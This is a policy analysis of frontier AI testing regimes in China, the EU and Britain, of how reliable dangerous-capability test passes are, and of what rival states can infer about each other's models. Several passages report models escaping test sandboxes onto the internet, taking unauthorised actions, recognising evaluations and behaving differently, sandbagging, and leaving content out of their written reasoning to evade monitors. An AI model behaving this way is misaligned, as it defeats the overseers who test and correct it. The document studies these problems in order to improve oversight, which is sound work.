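Some Chinese companies are already limiting what they release. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. In the company's own tests, M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and chained vulnerabilities together to attack MiniMax's infrastructure. Hogue-Spears wrote that summer that no Chinese developer had yet shipped a model in the class of Mythos, but MiniMax's description of M4 sounds a lot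 like one. DeepSeek has also published a risk policy with stricter conditions for releasing its strongest models. Judging by the published rules, both companies took these steps voluntarily.

### The EU's evaluation duty

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause harm across the whole market or society. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

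Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. A Chinese developer that releases weights in Europe could therefore have to test for dangers that its own government's procedure omits.

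The article does not specify when the evaluation must take place. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, sets out the expectation that it comes before a model's first sale. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also try hard to bring out a model's abilities, including any it might hide during a test.

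The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer completes before placing the model on the market. It explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two main exceptions. The developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and found none suitable.

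Developers send the report in confidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can deliver it up to 15 working days after release if they supply an interim version and the office accepts that they are acting in good faith. The public gets at most a summary, with commercially sensitive details removed. A developer that had taken the US government's classified cyber test presumably could not share its score with the office.

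For frontier models, the EU's AI Act only partly resembles China's system, although IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026) argues that the Act contains its own version of China's mechanism, a review built into the release process. A Chinese company needs the regulator to accept its filing before it can open a public service, but a developer in Europe decides for itself that the risk is acceptable, files its report and releases the model. The AI Office can object, usually after the release.

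Such objections have had legal force since 2 August 2026, although the duties began a year earlier. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the new powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

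A developer whose model was banned in Europe would lose a large market. It could still use the model at home and sell it to its own government, so the ban would do little to slow its country's progress in AI.

### Does EU law reach testing itself?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure. They reached the internet and, while looking for the test's answers, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* also describes a Meta model that reached the internet through a configuration error during outside testing and exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Anthropic has also disclosed escapes.

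By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that it had no right to ask, because the AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

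The lawyers can rely on clear text in the Act, which does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose. An accidental escape from a simulated environment doesn't fit that definition well.

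The Commission's better argument probably concerns when a model counts as being on the market. Its guidelines say a model's life begins with the main training run and includes the developer's later work on it. If the agents that escaped ran on versions of a model already on sale in Europe, the exemption for work before release might not apply. The Commission could also point to the Code, whose signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

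One way to reconcile the exemption with the duty to evaluate is that the law requires a developer to have tested its model by the time it sells it, but does not regulate the testing itself. On that reading, a model that is never sold is not covered at all. A recital supports this for internal deployment by excluding models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Whether a model that writes the code for its successor is "essential" to a product is debatable. If it is not, the EU's rules have the same gap as China's at the stage where AI may be speeding up AI research.

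### Britain's voluntary model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has no regulatory powers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit its pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also warn that its access to models depends on developers' goodwill and has been under threat. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that the institute was getting recent frontier models before deployment and that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

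AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes instead to develop good practice with industry, some of which could become formal standards. The paper also notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, which is when a voluntary tester most needs the developer's cooperation.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. The missing elements included statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, controls on internal deployment, and a power to stop a release. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to have access to models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, as happens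 with aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she contrasted the world's £2 trillion of annual AI spending with AISI's £80 million. The comparison is a little unfair because much of the larger sum pays for chips and buildings, but it indicates how small the public testing effort is.

The next day, in a BBC interview, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a British law. He argued that legislation would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost access to frontier models as a result, in part because the country needs those models to defend itself against the risks they create. He also noted that the strongest models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. "This is not something any one country could pass a law for", he said (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow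 Frontier AI*).

Reynolds is right that Britain has little leverage. A British testing rule could keep a model from British customers, but it could hardly stop an American company from training it or using it internally. His argument, which was mostly about laws meant to slow AI down, is weaker against a narrow duty to test. AISI already tests many of these models before release, so compulsory testing might add little delay if the tests stayed the same. A developer might still object to the precedent, or to giving officials the power to block a release.

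The EU offers some evidence on whether companies would leave. Its evaluation duty has applied since August 2025, and most of the leading American developers signed the Code instead of leaving the market. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and companies that accept the EU's rules might not accept similar ones in Britain, because the EU has more than six times Britain's population.

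Countries that don't regulate frontier AI can also lose access to it. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Hogue-Spears reports that Fable did not return globally until 1 July, so Britain, which had passed no law regulating frontier AI, lost access to it for more than two weeks.

The British government prefers international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, while keeping the option of acting at home before the talks end. The G20 is a better forum for this than a purely Western group because it includes both the United States and China.

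### Does a pass in one country count in another?

None of these governments appears to have agreed to accept another's test of a frontier model. There is also little to accept for now, because only China's procedure ends in anything like a pass. In the EU, a developer reports its own judgment that the risk is acceptable, and in Britain, AISI gives advice.

The Chinese result would be of almost no use to the AI Office. It shows that most sampled answers were free of forbidden content with the safeguards on, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A European model report would be just as unhelpful to the Cyberspace Administration, because a model could meet the Code's requirements on all four risks and still fail the Chinese test over its answers about Taiwan.

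Two testers examining the same danger can get very different results because of small differences in method. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who allows one attempt finds a 20 percent success rate. A tester who allows ten and counts any success finds 89 percent, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The version of the model, its tools and whether its safeguards are on can make as much difference.

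Risk thresholds also vary, even within the EU, because the Code lets each developer define the level of risk it considers acceptable. Two reports can therefore reach the same conclusion by different standards. A foreign regulator that wanted to rely on a report would need the underlying results and the method, which developers send in confidence.

Joint testing avoids some of these problems. The American and British institutes, for example, jointly tested a Claude model in 2024. China has no equivalent arrangement with either institute, but its new framework names some of the same dangers as the EU's Code, including cyberattacks and models that deceive their evaluators, so Chinese and Western testers could in principle agree on what to measure. For now, a Chinese filing number gives the US government no reason to think that a model is harmless or weak.

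## What does a passed test show?

A model passes a dangerous-capability test when testers look for a harmful ability and find too little of it to matter. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into similar ones. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool or deliberately underperformed. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that the ability is missing when the test was more likely to find the ability if the model had it.

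### From threat scenario to decision

A passed test covers only the threat scenarios that testers wrote down beforehand. Each scenario sets out who might misuse the model, what those people already know and what harm they could do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, points out that nobody can define a dangerous capability without a scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

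The testers then choose tasks to stand in for the harm, since they cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals). A stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task, and it can also be faulty. AISI once ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. If nobody noticed such a fault, every model would pass, because none could complete the dangerous task.

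Testers run the model on the tasks and compare the results with a baseline. In the Mythos 5.2 trial, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are estimates and opinions, and a control group working without the model would give firmer numbers.

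An older model can also serve as the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts that model below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. This saves time, but several modest differences can add up to a large one, and a mistake about the first model carries over to its successors.

A pass also depends on the threshold for how much ability is too much. No report in the Mythos 5.2 trial scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic again decided that it had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed but complained that it was unclear what higher score would have changed the decision. Thresholds can also change between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds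 for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing passes from before and after the change would need to know which definition applied to each.

The final decision usually rests on judgment as well as scores. Anthropic held its view of Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 "with some uncertainty". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A foreign government that sees only the result "below the threshold" misses most of these qualifications.

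### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends heavily on how long testers let it work. They usually set this limit in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 frontier models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

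On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from one million to ten million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and on two other benchmarks, one in medicine and one in software engineering, the higher limits added only about 0.3 points. Testers therefore cannot know whether a higher limit will help without trying it.

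The hacking results matter most here. On 71 challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The testers therefore measured only what the models could do with that much computation, and a well-funded state could pay for more. The models received feedback on whether they had succeeded, but a real attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that fixed limits may understate newer models' abilities more, because newer models are better at using extra computation to solve tasks.

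A model's test results also depend on its tools and instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions. In the Mythos 5.2 biology trial, teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, so the same model might have done better work with better software.

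Outside testers often have little time to evaluate a model. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409 would roughly double the testing time, but the extra time alone would not give a tester more of the developer's internal evidence.

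More time may not be enough if the tasks are too easy. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on its ability, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer.

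Realistic tests can also be dangerous to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access in a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. After some agents acted against real people, AISI tightened its controls. That was sensible, but a model tested without an attacker's tools may appear less capable than it would be if an attacker used it.

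A pass can also go out of date. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A verdict based only on the earlier version would have understated what the newer one could do. Even if a model's weights never change, users can make it more capable by finding better instructions or connecting it to new tools.

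Further training can change more. When Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, it used a variant with reduced safety training. A state that stole a model's weights, or downloaded openly published ones, could retrain the model in a similar way and could add specialist training that the original testers never tried. A rival therefore has good reason to ask which version passed, when, and how hard the testers tried.

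### When a model recognises the test

Even when testers have plenty of time, a model may behave unrepresentatively if it recognises that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use.

Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The experiment measured whether models can tell tests from real sessions when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

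Results from pre-release testing suggest that frontier models often consider whether they are being tested. On 2 December, AISI published a report about how frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs in one test. Anthropic looked for awareness inside the model as well as in its writing. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

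How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness of alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. This may be an improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore treat voiced awareness as a minimum estimate of actual awareness.

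The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) makes the lower figure harder to trust. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

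Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to do so over very long texts. AISI gave no figures for how common this is in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful. But testers often read a model's reasoning to find out why it failed a task, and they will learn less from it if the model can do more of the work without writing it down.

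There is less evidence about how awareness changes behaviour, and it is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes an experiment with a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

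OpenAI's research appears to contradict this. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A correct description and a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, because the line in the LessWrong experiment also revealed that the test was about behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is.

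Even experienced testers can disagree about why a model behaved well in a test. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test reported almost two months after the model's release, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

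Most of this evidence is about how models behave, but a rival state would worry more about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's position in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously. Anthropic's August risk report still lists, among its limitations, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Between states, sandbagging on request may be a bigger problem than spontaneous sandbagging, because a government that wanted to hide a model's strength could have the developer train it to fail an inspector's tests.

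OpenAI researchers have a partial remedy for evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying real conversations with a model before its release. The model suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and the method predicted later rates of misbehaviour better than the alternatives when those rates changed substantially. It probably helps less with rare dangers, such as a serious attempt to attack a power grid, because few ordinary conversations involve them.

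### Why the same pass reassures one government more than another

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much a pass should change someone's mind. Suppose 20 percent of new frontier models have a certain dangerous capability, and a test catches 70 percent of those models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

In an example with 1,000 models, 200 have a dangerous capability. The test catches 140 of them and passes 60. It also passes 760 of the 800 harmless models, so 820 models pass and 60 of those are dangerous. For a government that trusts the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

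A rival government sees the same pass but suspects the testers tried to find very little, perhaps by using short runs and poor tools. It thinks the test would catch only 20 percent of dangerous models. On that assumption, 160 dangerous models pass along with the 760 harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 160 in 920 chance of being dangerous, or about 17 percent, so the rival has learned almost nothing from the pass.

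If *p* is the chance before the test that a model is dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* the share of safe models it wrongly flags, then the chance that the model is dangerous after passing is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. The two governments disagree only about *c*. A rival that thought the test equally likely to be honest or arranged would use the average value of *c*, 45 percent, and put the chance of danger after a pass at about 13 percent.

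Rendall and colleagues argue that capability assessments are so imprecise that different parties will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The calculation shows that two sides can disagree in this way even when both accept the published result. To reassure its rival, the testing state would have to convince the rival that the test was good. Whether it can do so without exposing the model is a separate technical problem.

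A failed test would affect the distrustful rival much more than a pass would. If the rival still assumes that the test catches 20 percent of dangerous models, it would expect only 80 of every 1,000 models to fail, 40 of them dangerous and 40 harmless. A failure would therefore raise its estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 50 percent.

A second test helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If the two tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a second pass lowers the trusting government's estimate from about 7 percent to about 2.4 percent. But two testers who use the same tasks and the same short time limit will tend to miss the same models, so a second pass adds little.

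Real testers know their catch rate far less precisely than this, because nobody has a large collection of known dangerous frontier models on which to measure it.

### What imperfect tests have caught

A test can be worth requiring even if a pass proves little. In the example, the trusted test catches 140 of the 200 dangerous models and raises 40 false alarms. The test that the rival suspects was rigged would still catch 40 of the 200. A government that wants to prevent harm at home can count those catches as a benefit whether or not the test reassures anyone abroad.

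The clearest real case of testing changing a release is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of what it did in hacking tests. Testing has since led to smaller changes in other releases. In September, tests showed that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released. The company widened the safety margin on Fable 5.1's safeguards, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Later that month, it temporarily did the same for Opus 5.5.

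Tests of safeguards also seem to have been useful. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable. AISI works with the companies on their safeguards, so its findings may have contributed, but the figures don't show how much of the increase, if any, was due to them rather than to the companies' own work.

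A rival may find these cases more believable than a passed test, because Anthropic gave up sales or inconvenienced customers by acting on the results. The rival could still suspect some advertising, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also implying that the model is very capable.

The cases also come from a developer that chose to look for dangers and act on them. A mandatory test would have to work on companies that would prefer to find nothing. A law can specify the tasks and the number of days, but it is much harder to make a reluctant developer search hard for reasons not to release its own product. This is a strong argument for having outside testers do the work, with enough access and computing power to do it properly.

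## How much can a rival state see or infer?

A rival government is in a worse position than any outside tester, because no developer gives it access. It can read what developers publish, test the models it can get hold of, draw conclusions from delays and new data centres, and spy. It can understand the models already on sale fairly well this way, but it learns much less about the ones that matter most in a race, which are those a company is using but has not released.

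### What developers publish

American developers publish a good deal of information. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave the date internal use began, which a rival could not have learned from customer access or satellite imagery. But developers decide how much to disclose, and an outside review in the autumn of 2026 shows the limits of Anthropic's disclosure.

METR, a nonprofit tester, reviewed Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is also what a rival would most like to know. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company and finished in late October. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use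 of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Readers cannot check much of the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

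Some figures are still public. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

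This range is too wide to plan around. Suppose a rival's laboratories keep to the old pace for a year. Anthropic would gain 3.6 months of old-pace progress on them if it moved 1.3 times as fast, 12 months at twice the pace, and 24 months at three times the pace. A gain of 3.6 months might justify a larger research budget, while a gain of 24 months might look like an emergency.

Even a spy who copied all the redacted pages would have trouble interpreting them. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain how to put it together. The spy would also be unable to interview anyone about it.

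Readers can also see their fears confirmed in such a report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck, but a nervous defence ministry might give those caveats less weight.

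A developer's own summary can leave out even more. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

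The public sentence may well have been true, but it did not show how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign analyst with only the public report would probably have thought the models were still some way from that threshold.

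The February edition of the risk report had a similar weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the edition relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. A law requiring developers to publish summaries would produce more documents like this. Foreign readers would learn the conclusions but have to guess how narrow the margins were.

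### What a rival can measure for itself

A government can test a model it can download instead of relying on the developer's claims. CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking also measured how heavily the model censored its answers in several languages and how often people downloaded it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's new name and lists the centre's tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. The centre published its evaluations from the spring and summer of 2026 under the old name.

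In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that the setup was correct. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and fixed the list before seeing any results. Two used material that was unlikely to be in the model's training data. One of these was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

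CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to combine the scores. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI found the values that best fit the results and converted them to a scale on which each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

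DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. By this method, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested it was roughly level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent or more on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests barely distinguished them. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent to DeepSeek V4's 44 on PortBench, and 71 to 32 on a set of hacking challenges.

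CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper, which put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models. A government could thus have found public documents that put the same model's lag at two months, three to six months or eight months.

Testing can also reveal capabilities a developer has not published. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without any hacking scores. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported scores and found that the model's hacking skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released in February. CAISI had downloaded the weights and run them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them, so the results may understate what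 a determined user could do.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and before its weights were due. The institutes could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how the company hosted K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

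The other main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

China can also learn about American models from these reports. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 percent. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given Mythos Preview a score of 57.2 percent on the same benchmark. The test conditions seem to have changed a little in between, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21 to 24 percent, but that change is much too small to account for the difference. A Chinese analyst could reasonably infer that the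 US government had tested several models clearly better at this kind of hacking than Mythos Preview.

China would find it harder to run tests like CAISI's on American models, because the strongest ones are closed. A Chinese institute would have to query them over the internet, where the developer can log each question and close suspicious accounts. It would also face the same safeguards as ordinary customers, whereas CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Chinese testers could still measure skill in mathematics and ordinary programming, where safeguards seldom interfere, and estimate general ability from that. If their government ran such tests for intelligence purposes, it would have little reason to publish the results.

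Published estimates of the gap are also hard to compare because they use different units. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October. AISI measured the gap in time. It found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran its tests, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Both estimates could be right, since CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 eight months behind even though its mathematics scores were within 3 points of GPT-5.5's.

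### Reading a delay: Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. From this, Beijing could be fairly sure that an American company had an unusually strong hacking model and had been using it internally since February. By July Beijing also had a government measurement, because CAISI had published Mythos Preview's scores in the appendix to its report on GLM-5.2. The model scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which was available to the public.

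Anthropic's motive was harder to judge from abroad. The company said it held the model back because of the hacking results. But a company might also do so because it lacked the chips to serve many customers, wanted publicity, preferred to keep the model for its own research or was under quiet government pressure. Any of these would have looked much the same from Beijing. The general release of Fable 5 in June, with safeguards, was evidence against Anthropic wanting to keep such models to itself, but it was also consistent with a chip shortage that had eased.

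Beijing could not tell from the release how much computing power had gone into training. If the jump in ability came mainly from a larger training run, American limits on chip exports would make the gains hard to copy. If it came mainly from a new method, a Chinese laboratory might reproduce it within months. Beijing also could not know whether American intelligence agencies had a version without safeguards, or whether Anthropic was already training something stronger. The published tests used common software and showed little about how the model would perform against a well-defended military network.

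The case also shows why comparisons of released models can mislead. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally fifteen weeks, or about three and a half months, before the public launch of Fable 5. If a Chinese company releases its models after only two weeks of internal use, the gap between existing models is larger than the gap between released ones. The true gap is the release gap, plus the time the American company holds its model before release, minus the time the Chinese company does. With CAISI's eight-month release gap, that gives 8 + 3.5 − 0.5, or 11 months. If Chinese companies held their models for just as long as American ones, the true gap would be eight months. Neither government can be sure how long the other side's companies hold their models.

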